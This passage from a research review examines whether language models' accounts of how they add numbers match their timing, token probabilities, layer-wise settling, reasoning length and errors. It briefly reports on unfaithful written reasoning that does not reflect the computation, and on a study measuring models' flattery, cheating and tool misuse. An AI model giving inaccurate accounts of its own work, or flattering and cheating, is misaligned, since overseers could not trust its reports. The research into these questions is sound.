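Someone who times a commercial model through an API also measures delays unrelated to the sum. The request travels to the provider and may wait in a queue. The server processes it in a batch with other people's requests, because fetching the network's weights from memory is slow and one fetch can serve many requests. The time per token depends on how many requests share the batch and how long their texts are, so the same sum may take longer at a busy hour.

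Speculative decoding causes a subtler problem. To save time, a provider can have a small model draft the next few tokens and a large model check them in one pass. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. Suppose an answer has six one-digit tokens and the small model drafts five at a time. If the large model accepts all five, it adds the sixth and finishes in one pass. If it rejects the second digit, it needs at least one more pass.

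Time then depends on how difficult the sum is for the small model. If the small model used one-digit lookahead, its drafts would often fail where a column's digits add to 9. Those sums would take longer even if the large model added in some other way. The user would see signs of lookahead in the times and mistakenly attribute them to the large model. Providers don't always say whether they use this technique.

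Averaging reduces the effect of random delays but does not remove this kind of bias. If delays vary with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, 3,200 requests of each type give a standard error of 2.5 milliseconds on the difference between the two averages. The researcher should mix the types of sum at random, so that a busy period affects them equally. Running an open model on one's own computer, one request at a time and without speculative decoding, is simpler, but the time for a direct answer should then reflect little except the number of tokens. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that researchers at MIT counted a reasoning model's tokens instead of timing it for a similar reason, because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the model's effort.

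### Token probabilities

At the end of each forward pass, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It may write 403 correctly after giving the first digit, 4, a probability of 0.99 or only 0.5. Researchers often convert these probabilities to surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. With logarithms to base 2, the surprisal of the 4 is about 0.01 bits at a probability of 0.99 and 1 bit at 0.5.

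This makes a single correct answer informative. If the model uses one-digit lookahead, for example, its uncertainty about the first digit of 147+256 should be visible even when it writes 403.

There is some evidence that models' probabilities follow human response times. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) describes earlier research on logical reasoning in which models were more confident about problems that people answered faster. That research measured confidence as the gap in log-probability between a model's top answer and the next best.

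A probability measures how uncertain the output is, not how many steps produced it. A network could carry a one through ten columns and assign nearly all the probability to one answer, or recall an answer in a single step and split the probability between two similar sums. To test a self-report with probabilities, researchers therefore have to work out where the reported method would leave the model uncertain, not just count its steps.

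If a model has already reached 403 in its written working, it only has to copy the number into its final answer, so it will give each digit a probability near 1 however hard the sum was. The informative probabilities are those given when each digit first appears in the working, and a provider that hides the working hides these too.

Even for direct answers, some APIs return the probability of each chosen token and a few of the most likely alternatives, while others return no probabilities. A provider may also offer them for only some of its models. People who run an open model themselves can always read the full list. If an API returns no probabilities but lets the user set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, the user can estimate them more slowly by asking the same question many times. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities,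 so a wrong first digit with a probability of 1 percent should appear about ten times in 1,000 answers.

### The layer at which an answer settles

Every token passes through all the layers, but a network may need fewer layers to reach some predictions than others. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose the number of layers needed as a measure of effort. They take the network's internal state after each layer and apply the final step that normally turns the last layer's state into probabilities. This shows roughly what the network would predict if it stopped there.

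They then compare the prediction p at layer l with the final prediction q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = H((p+q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. D is 0 when the two predictions are identical and largest when they have no likely token in common. The settling depth is the first layer at which D is 0.5 or less. A token counts as a "deep-thinking token" if it settles in about the last 15 percent of the layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer network). The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

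In one response that Chen and colleagues plot in detail, words like "and" and "is" settled early. Tokens after operators such as + and = settled late, as did the answer, 13, when it first appeared. The 13 settled earlier when the model repeated it. So the measure seems to distinguish working out a number from copying it.

Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether the ratio predicts correct answers. They collected 25 responses to each question from eight versions of reasoning models, on three mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. For each measure, they sorted the responses into five groups, from lowest to highest, and correlated the measure with accuracy across the groups.

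| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | −0.59 | −0.99 and 0.87 |
| Average log-probability | 0.53 | −0.86 and 0.98 |
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.69 | −0.66 and 0.98 |

Correlations across only five averages tend to be extreme, and the correlation for every measure had the opposite sign for at least one combination of model and test. Accuracy also differs from effort, so a measure could predict which responses are correct without showing how many steps they took.

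Settling depth would still be useful for addition. If a network passes carries from column to column within one forward pass, the first digit of a direct answer should settle later when the sum has a long carry chain than when it has the same number of carries in short chains. One-digit lookahead predicts no such delay, because it never checks more than one column. The test would need a threshold below 0.5. If a layer splits its probability evenly between 3 and 4 and the final layer puts all of its probability on 4, D is only about 0.31 bits, so a threshold of 0.5 would count the digit as settled even though the earlier layer doesn't yet favour 4.

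The final step may also be a poor way to read the earlier layers. A network could have worked out a digit by layer 15 but hold it in a form that the final step can't read until layer 30. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) reduces this problem by using small translators, one for each layer, that other researchers had already trained. It tested ten older models on 81,957 words from studies of reading. People read a word more slowly if the models settled on it later, even among equally surprising words. The improvement in predicting reading times was small, about a third of what entropy contributed, and it varied a lot between collections of texts.

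*Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (2025) argues more broadly that the course of a forward pass can help explain human processing, so models can be more than black boxes that turn stimuli into responses. According to Riccio and Maturo, this line of work has also improved predictions of people's response times in recall, categorisation and reasoning. These results make settling depth the closest counterpart to response time for a direct answer, but measuring it requires access to the network's internal states, which users of commercial models don't have.

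### The length of written working

Length in tokens is the most common measure of a reasoning model's effort because anyone can count the tokens in visible working, and some providers report the count even when they hide the text. Davidson obtained counts for the closed models o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) and Grok 4 (xAI).

The best-known result comes from Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms and puzzles with coloured grids. The models tended to write more tokens before answering the problems that took people longer. According to MIT News, arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and the grid puzzles the most.

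Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within a task. Across tasks, the correlation between the averages for each kind of problem was 0.97.

The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual problems. This can make a large difference, as it did in Davidson's own experiment, where 1,854 people and six models judged which of two social media posts was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. For individual decisions, the correlation between people's response times and the models' token counts was between 0.15 and 0.19. When Davidson grouped the decisions by the kinds of slur in the two posts, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

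The within-task figure matters more for testing how a model adds, because the test has to distinguish one sum from another. A correlation of 0.57 means human times account for about a third of the variation in length. The rest could include differences in method, but also in how wordy the model happened to be.

### Three objections to the comparison with people

Three letters criticised the study, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. The accounts below are based on the summaries by Hu and Wang and by Davidson.

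Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, and compared them to a bird and a car. De Varda and colleagues replied that they had not claimed a shared mechanism. In their view, people and models both adapt their effort to the demands of a problem, and that match is worth explaining whatever the mechanisms are. This is a fair defence of their study, but a self-report such as "I added the ones and carried the 1" is a claim about mechanism. A match in effort can't confirm it if quite different mechanisms would produce the same match.

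Vankov and colleagues asked whether the models were adjusting their effort at all. They varied the reasoning effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and this barely affected accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long working for problems as easy as 2+2. The researchers concluded that models may have learned how much text usually goes with each kind of problem.

De Varda and colleagues answered that length is linked to accuracy and rises with several kinds of complexity, and they treated 2+2 as a special case at the bottom of the scale. Davidson adds that many reasoning models learn not only by imitating worked examples but also through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Neither answer rules out a learned habit, because a model rewarded for correct answers could still learn to write more whenever a problem looks hard.

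Hu's letter suggested that the working may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce later text without faithfully representing the computation. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes related research in which 30 to 60 percent of models' thinking steps had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. De Varda and colleagues replied that working need not be faithful for its length to follow human response times. They are right, so the length could follow human times closely even if the written steps were false.

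### Carries and the effort setting

Hu, who appears to have written the letter about scaffolding, and Wang tested some of these objections with GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They ran each of six tasks from de Varda and colleagues at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The arithmetic consisted of 84 problems in numerals and 84 in words, with response times from 60 people.

The correlation between length in tokens and human response times barely changed with the effort setting. Hu and Wang take this as a sign that the match comes from training and is not easily disturbed. But the setting also barely changed length on arithmetic, where the ratio of high-effort to low-effort length was about 1.0 for both models. Hu and Wang write that an unchanged correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change length. By that standard, their arithmetic results can't show that the match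 survives a change in effort. The setting may instead act as an upper limit on length that short arithmetic problems never reach.

Effort settings sometimes have a stronger effect. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that in a task involving simple choices, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. A researcher studying addition should therefore hold the setting constant and check how it affects the model being tested.

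A lower effort setting also doesn't necessarily make a model reason more efficiently. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested the effort settings of the same two GPT-OSS models on science and general knowledge questions. They point out that shorter working may only mean that the model stopped sooner, so they compared pairs of runs on the same question at matched points in the reasoning.

The more relevant part of Hu and Wang's study compares easier and harder arithmetic problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, no carry against a carry, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. Across two formats, two models and three effort levels, the models wrote more for the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons. The exception was a negligible difference for GPT-OSS-20B between one- and two-digit problems written in words.

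Since effort made almost no difference on arithmetic, the 48 comparisons are closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times. Even 16 out of 16 would be unlikely by chance. But difficulty isn't needed to explain some of the differences, because a model that begins by restating the problem will write more for three numbers than for two, whatever method it then uses.

The carry contrast is more useful, but the evidence for it is thinner. People took significantly longer on problems with carries when the problems were in numerals (p = 0.007) but not when they were in words (p = 0.26). In the two models' combined results, the effect of carries on length was not quite significant for numerals (p about 0.08) and not close to significant for words. On its own, GPT-OSS-120B showed a significant effect for numerals at all three effort levels (p below 0.03).

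Hu and Wang argue that this resemblance to people is evidence against a general habit of wordiness. It is evidence against a habit of writing the same amount for every sum, but it doesn't show that the larger model needed extra computation for a carry. A model that writes out the school method has to write something like "carry the 1" when there is a carry and can leave it out when there isn't. Those words take up tokens even if the network already had the answer. Qwen3-32B recorded mostly false carries and still got many sums right, which shows that a model's answer need not follow from its written steps.

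### Failed attempts and other tasks

Models also tend to write more when they have difficulty with a problem. Chen and colleagues found that longer responses were usually less accurate, but this could be because harder questions lead to both longer responses and more errors. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) therefore used de Varda and colleagues' data to compare attempts at the same problem. On the grid puzzles, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, whereas models produced longer working when they failed. The models' failed working on these puzzles also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful working of the same length.

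The result depends on the task. When Wang analysed people and models separately on relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer in both groups, although a joint analysis still found a difference between them. Each model made only one attempt per problem, so the comparison is between different models, not between one model's successful and failed runs. Wang left arithmetic out because the models got nearly everything right, but the same thing could happen when models add numbers. If a model finishes a sum and then redoes it to check the result, its token count doubles, though the method takes no more steps.

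Later studies of other tasks have had mixed results. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gave 120 people and seven reasoning models 160 short stories with the middle missing and asked which of two explanations fitted better. After controlling for problem length, the correlation between human response times and the models' token counts ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but was told to think step by step, reached 0.20. This was not significantly lower than the 0.33 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so the correlation may not depend much on training to reason.

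Arthur also found that single runs are noisy. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation was 0.41 with one run per problem, when the model always picked the most likely token. It rose to 0.55 when Arthur averaged 25 runs per problem at the randomness setting the model's developer recommends. Researchers who study addition should also average repeated runs of each sum, since one extra carry may add only a few tokens.

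*Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used invented words that look Italian, such as "mavinchi", and asked which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. The number of tokens that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini used had no consistent relation to how difficult people found the items. Italian speakers seem to judge such words by the associations of their parts, and the models often split the words into different parts. A model's effort may therefore stop resembling a person's when the two receive the problem in different pieces. Long numbers raise a similar concern, because many models read digits in groups of three, while people read them individually.

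### What a test of self-reports would need

De Varda and colleagues' study and those that built on it compare models with people. None asked a model how it had solved a problem and then checked whether its effort fitted the description. Davidson came closest, by examining summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's working. When both posts contained the same slur, the summaries more often mentioned secondary details such as replies and likes, as expected if the model had to find other grounds for its decision. But the summaries covered working written before the decision, not explanations the model gave afterwards.

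Testing a self-report requires a prediction, derived from the report, of how effort should vary from sum to sum, and a rival method that would produce a different pattern. Human response times aren't needed, because a model could take longer over the same sums as people do and still misdescribe its method, or differ from people and describe it correctly.

The sums 267+488 and 299+456 are a suitable pair. Both equal 755, and both have column totals of 15, 15 and 7, including two carries. A model that adds in columns should produce working of equal length for both. Rounding makes 299+456 much easier, because it becomes 300+456−1. If a model's account is that it added both sums in columns, but its working for 299+456 is consistently much shorter, the account is probably wrong about that sum. This resembles Siegler and Stern's test with problems like 18+5−5. The comparison is most useful when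 a provider hides the working but reveals its length, because a researcher who can see the working can read whether the model rounded.

The researcher should use many such pairs and run each sum repeatedly at a fixed effort setting. Telling the model to add in columns in one condition and to round in another would also help to show how many tokens each method normally takes. Where the working is visible, the researcher should count the tokens up to the first complete answer separately from any later checking. The researcher should preferably remove the working from the conversation before asking about the method, because a model that can still see the working may read the method from it.

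Even a good match between the length of a model's written working and its later report would show only that the model's two descriptions agree. If a model writes out column addition and later says that it added in columns, the length of the working will fit the report whether or not those steps produced the answer.

The length and clock time of a direct answer such as 95 don't show how the network found it, because the answer takes one or two tokens whatever the method. To check a model's report about such an answer without relying on errors, a researcher has to use token probabilities, or settling depth if the model is open, and work out what the reported method predicts for those measures rather than for response time.

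## Do models' explanations predict their behaviour?

In the tests described so far, a researcher works out what a model's report implies. Another approach is to give the report to a person or a second model and see whether it helps them predict what the first model will do. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability because the predictions are about changed versions of a question. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses the idea to train models, gives the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a reader can predict which harmless requests the model will refuse.

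A typical experiment has five steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researcher changes the question slightly.
3. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed question.
4. The predictor reads the explanation and guesses again.
5. The model answers the changed question, and the researcher checks both guesses.

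*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′) for the guesses, where x is the original question, y the answer, x′ the changed question and e the explanation. The only difference is that the second guess includes e, so a consistent improvement should come from the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this experiment on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Most questions described a person in a few lines and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The researchers took 7,000 pairs of questions from seven existing datasets. In most pairs, the changed question differed from the original in only one or two details. Five models, four of them among the 18, acted as predictors.

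If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the measure is

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy rose from 71.2 to 81.4 percent, about 10 of a possible 29 points, which is a gain of 36 percent. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The smallest model had the lowest gain, but the fairly small Gemma 3 4B had the highest, and Claude Opus 4.5 had a gain of only 28 percent.

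Explanations also misled the predictors. In 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading one. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

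Part of the gain may have little to do with the information the explanations gave about the model. In cases where changing the question left the model's answer the same, the predictors wrongly predicted a different answer 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent of the time with it. An explanation could reduce these errors just by making the original answer sound well founded.

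To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model from another family that gave the same answer. The table shows the gain, in percent, averaged over three models from each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
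| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider can't learn from its answers. Some of the advantage may come from the written working available to a reasoning model when it generates an explanation. But the Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, had an advantage too.

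The advantage is small, though, since another model's explanation still produced about nine tenths of the gain. The advantage also need not come from a model knowing how it reached its decision. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. If each model simply lists whatever it generally considers important, its explanation will fit its own decisions better than another model's does, even if it retains no information about how it decided. In arithmetic, models have no such differences of opinion, so their explanations could not gain an advantage this way.

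### People as predictors

Explanations seem to help people less than they help models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge and reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. They predicted its answers to altered versions of these questions with 61.4 percent accuracy before reading its explanations and 63.4 percent afterwards. With 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Yet the volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

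The explanations raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. The judges could decide that they had too little information to answer, so some of this improvement may only mean that they guessed more often. On the questions that the volunteers also answered, the model judge agreed with them only about 60 percent of the time, so a gain for model judges is weak evidence that an explanation would help a human reader.

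The results also depended on how the researchers changed the questions. The volunteers improved by six points when the new question included an extra fact, but got slightly worse on questions that GPT-3.5 had written. From the volunteers' comments, Hong and Roth conclude that explanations helped most when they included a criterion that applied directly to the new question. Some volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. "I carried the 1" could mislead in this way, since it sounds precise but doesn't identify which sums the model will get wrong.

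### Models that predict themselves

A researcher can also leave out the explanation and ask the model to predict what it will do. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict some property of an answer they would give, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. The models had to make these predictions without written working.

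Before special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common reply would. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on records of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same kind of records about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8 percent. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in capability can't fully explain the results. A shortage of data doesn't explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy on Llama either, because that accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent even with more examples.

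Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further on questions about itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent. This result is harder to explain by the model having memorised facts about itself.

Models could not, however, predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up like "Are you sure?" would sway them. On such questions, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.5 percent for GPT-4o predicting Llama's.

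Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself. It internally works out the answer it would give, then reads off the property it was asked about. This would explain why self-prediction fails for long outputs, which a network can't produce within a forward pass. It would also mean that successful self-prediction is weak evidence about whether strategy reports are accurate, since a model could correctly predict that it will give the wrong answer 303 to 147+256 without any information about why.

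Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that the two models in such a comparison differ in many ways besides access to themselves. Even if a model answers questions about itself from general knowledge, that knowledge may fit its own behaviour best, because the model resembles itself more than any other model does. They therefore recommend comparing the model with a near-identical one.

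Their study of grammatical judgments covered 21 open models, including versions of OLMo 2 whose training had started from different random settings. They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences with its reply when asked which was grammatical. The two measures were only weakly correlated (at most 0.25). Replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but a model had no additional advantage in predicting itself. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result. None of the models had received Binder's kind of training, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that models may be able to learn to predict themselves but don't ordinarily do so.

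In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for privileged access. By this standard, a model introspects only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computing or less. They compare a model that falls short to someone who reads a thermometer that another person has used on them and correctly announces that they have a fever, which anyone could have learned from the same thermometer.

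In one experiment, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature setting was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same sentence. If introspection requires a model to report something about itself that an outsider could not easily produce, a description of column addition is not evidence of it, since an outsider can copy one from a textbook.

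Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add the condition that a model must represent its own internal states as such, not just use them. They consider Binder's results consistent with self-simulation, which would give a model privileged access but would not meet this condition.

Besides questioning claims that models notice altered activations, Singh and colleagues re-examined studies in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input text did about as well as the models or better. In one of the studies, when the researchers changed the labels so that they could not be predicted from the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the most common label. A check on an arithmetic report doesn't need the condition about representing internal states, because a report can be accurate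 however the model produced it. The comparison with input-only classifiers is useful, though, because anyone, including the model, can see from 299+456 that rounding would be convenient.

Training may improve models' knowledge of what influences them. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in a collection of mostly real user conversations, then edited the prompts to find what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a short program and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's two inputs had their original names, "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

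Karvonen and colleagues trained models to say whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models became much better at this, even on prompts from a different source. Training them to write free-form explanations had weaker and more mixed results. For arithmetic, this suggests that asking a model a specific question, such as whether it would still have made an error if the units digits had been smaller, may get a better answer than asking "How did you add these?"

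### Whose behaviour does the report describe?

A model's reports about itself can predict its behaviour simply because models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this with nine sets of tasks, including flattery, cheating, misuse of tools and accuracy in different subjects. They asked each model how often it would behave in a certain way under various conditions, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

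| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, averaged, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

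Averaging cancels out some of the noise in individual answers, which may explain part of the other models' lead. A fairer test compares how well each model's answers fit its own behaviour with how well they fit other models' behaviour. The correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so the answers were barely specific to the model that gave them. Larger models' answers were no more specific. Models also described themselves more favourably than AI agents in general.

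These results are less encouraging than Mayne and colleagues', possibly because the questions differed. Naming the factors behind one decision may be easier for a model than estimating how often it does something across many situations. In both studies, though, another model's account was nearly as useful as the model's own, or more so. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

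In an experiment described by Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models then reported those weights fairly accurately. General knowledge could not have supplied random weights, so the reports were about the models themselves, though the models may have relied on stored facts rather than observing the decision.

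### A test with matched sums

The same comparison would work for addition. Suppose a model says after every sum that it added the columns from right to left and carried where necessary. One predictor reads this report, and another reads a textbook description of column addition. Both then predict which sums the model will get wrong.

Each sum in the table represents many sums with the same pattern of digits. The last column assumes that the model makes errors at about the same rates as Mistral-7B did in Baeumel and colleagues' experiment. Baeumel and colleagues did not ask Mistral-7B how it had added.

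| Sum | Carries | Forecast from the model's report | Forecast from the textbook | Forecast from one-digit lookahead | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147+256=403 | 2 | Most errors | Most errors | Errors | 23% |
| 152+251=403 | 1 | Some errors | Some errors | No errors | 0% |
| 146+251=397 | 0 | No errors | No errors | Errors | 29% |
| 148+249=397 | 1 | Some errors | Some errors | No errors | 0% |

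A simple way to score the forecasts is to pair each sum that produces errors with each one that doesn't, which gives four pairs, and ask which sum in each pair is harder for the model. Someone who relies on the model's report will be right about the two pairs with 147+256 and wrong about the two with 146+251, which is no better than chance. Someone who relies on lookahead instead will be right about all four. The report would therefore be a poor account of how the model produced these answers.

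Using pairs works better here than asking predictors what the model will answer. If the model gets 99 percent of sums right, a predictor who just does the sums correctly will be right 99 percent of the time without seeing any explanation. A₀ in the formula for the gain is then 0.99, and one extra correct guess in a thousand raises the gain by 10 percentage points.

The model's report and the textbook lead to the same predictions. If the model's errors had followed the number of carries exactly, the report would have been accurate, but the textbook would have predicted the errors just as well. This comparison can therefore show that a standard report is wrong, but not that the model drew on any knowledge of itself. To predict the errors better than the textbook, the report would have to include something the textbook leaves out, such as that the model wrote the hundreds first and was unsure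 whether to carry when the tens added to 9.

Follow-up questions might bring out such details, provided they don't suggest the answer. The researcher should also ask a second model the same questions about the first model's answers, and see which model's account better predicts the errors. Each sum needs a new conversation because questions can shift a model's internal state. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) found such shifts even after a neutral question about the length of the model's last response.

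The second model is difficult to choose. Song, Mahowald and Hu's argument implies that it should be as similar to the first as possible, but a close copy may make the same errors, and then the first model's account would fit both equally well. Blandfort and Pawar found this problem in tests of capability, where models largely agreed on which subjects were hard and only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to one model. Llama-3-8B was almost perfect on the three-digit sums that Mistral-7B had difficulty with, so their errors differ enough, but the two models are far from being copies.

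A researcher could instead create the difference by training one of two copies of a small open model on sums whose answers follow an unusual rule, such as never carrying when a column totals exactly 10, without stating the rule. The researcher would then ask both copies how they add. If only the altered copy's account changed, and the new account predicted its new errors, this would be good evidence that the account was about that model. If both copies still described the method taught in school, their accounts would evidently not track how they add.

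No published study appears to have compared the strategies that models report for arithmetic with the errors they make on individual sums. Yan and colleagues collected explanations, but only to see whether explaining changed performance. Two other studies are closely related but don't use self-reports. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used a network's activations to predict, with over 90 percent accuracy, whether its answer to a three-digit addition was right. *The Validation Gap* (2025) examines why models are poor at checking arithmetic, and reports that the checking happens mostly in earlier layers, before the network has fully computed the result. Sun and colleagues' result means that a network's activations contain information about its mistakes, but no one has tested whether the model's account of how it added reflects any of that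 information.

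## What internal evidence shows, and whether outside tests would have found it

Researchers who can read and alter a network's activations can check the conclusions outsiders draw from its errors and effort. Four studies have used this access to work out how models add when they answer directly. All four included Llama 3 8B or its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models can't fully explain why the studies' accounts differ.

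All four rely on some form of activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one sum and stores the activity of part of the network, then runs the model on a second sum, replacing that part's activity with the stored activity. If the model's answer moves towards the answer to the first sum, that part helps produce the model's answers.

### Four accounts of direct addition

The "bag of heuristics" account holds that models add by combining many small rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* tested it on Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using numbers and answers that each fit in one token. A few components copy the two numbers to the final position, and neurons in the later layers produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The researchers matched 91 percent of these neurons with a simple rule, such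 as activating when the result is between 150 and 180.

They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy started at 95 percent and fell by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell nearly to zero when they switched off 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem. The labels are approximate, because a neuron had to match a rule on only 60 percent of the relevant problems, and the researchers chose the rules themselves.

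In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue instead that models add using a definite algorithm. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number by its position along a line and on several circles, which together form a kind of helix. On a circle with period T, the number a sits a/T turns from the circle's starting point, so numbers that differ by T share a position. The main periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100.

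To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. For 36+59:

- On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 3.6 turns and 59 at 5.9. The total is 9.5 turns, which is the same position as half a turn, so the last digit is 5.
- On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, which is the position of 95.

The method has no step that carries a 1. The large circle alone would be enough if the network could read it exactly, but 95 and 96 are only a hundredth of a turn apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

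To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark calculated what a number's internal state should be and substituted it for the real one. On their measure of how far this restored the right answer, the calculated state scored 7.21 and the real one 8.34. This is good evidence that the models use this code for numbers. The evidence for the rotation is less direct. It comes mainly from GPT-J, where the state at the final position fits a helix for the answer, but a network could reach that state another way.

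*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced the step in more detail in Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the addition takes place in layer 18 of 32, mainly in 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's total. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons instead left it at 86 percent. The 28 neurons divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Two of them deal with whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only those two moved probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

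The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked what month is six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the internal state from such questions into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the predicted number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, in over 60 percent of cases, and it never gave a month.

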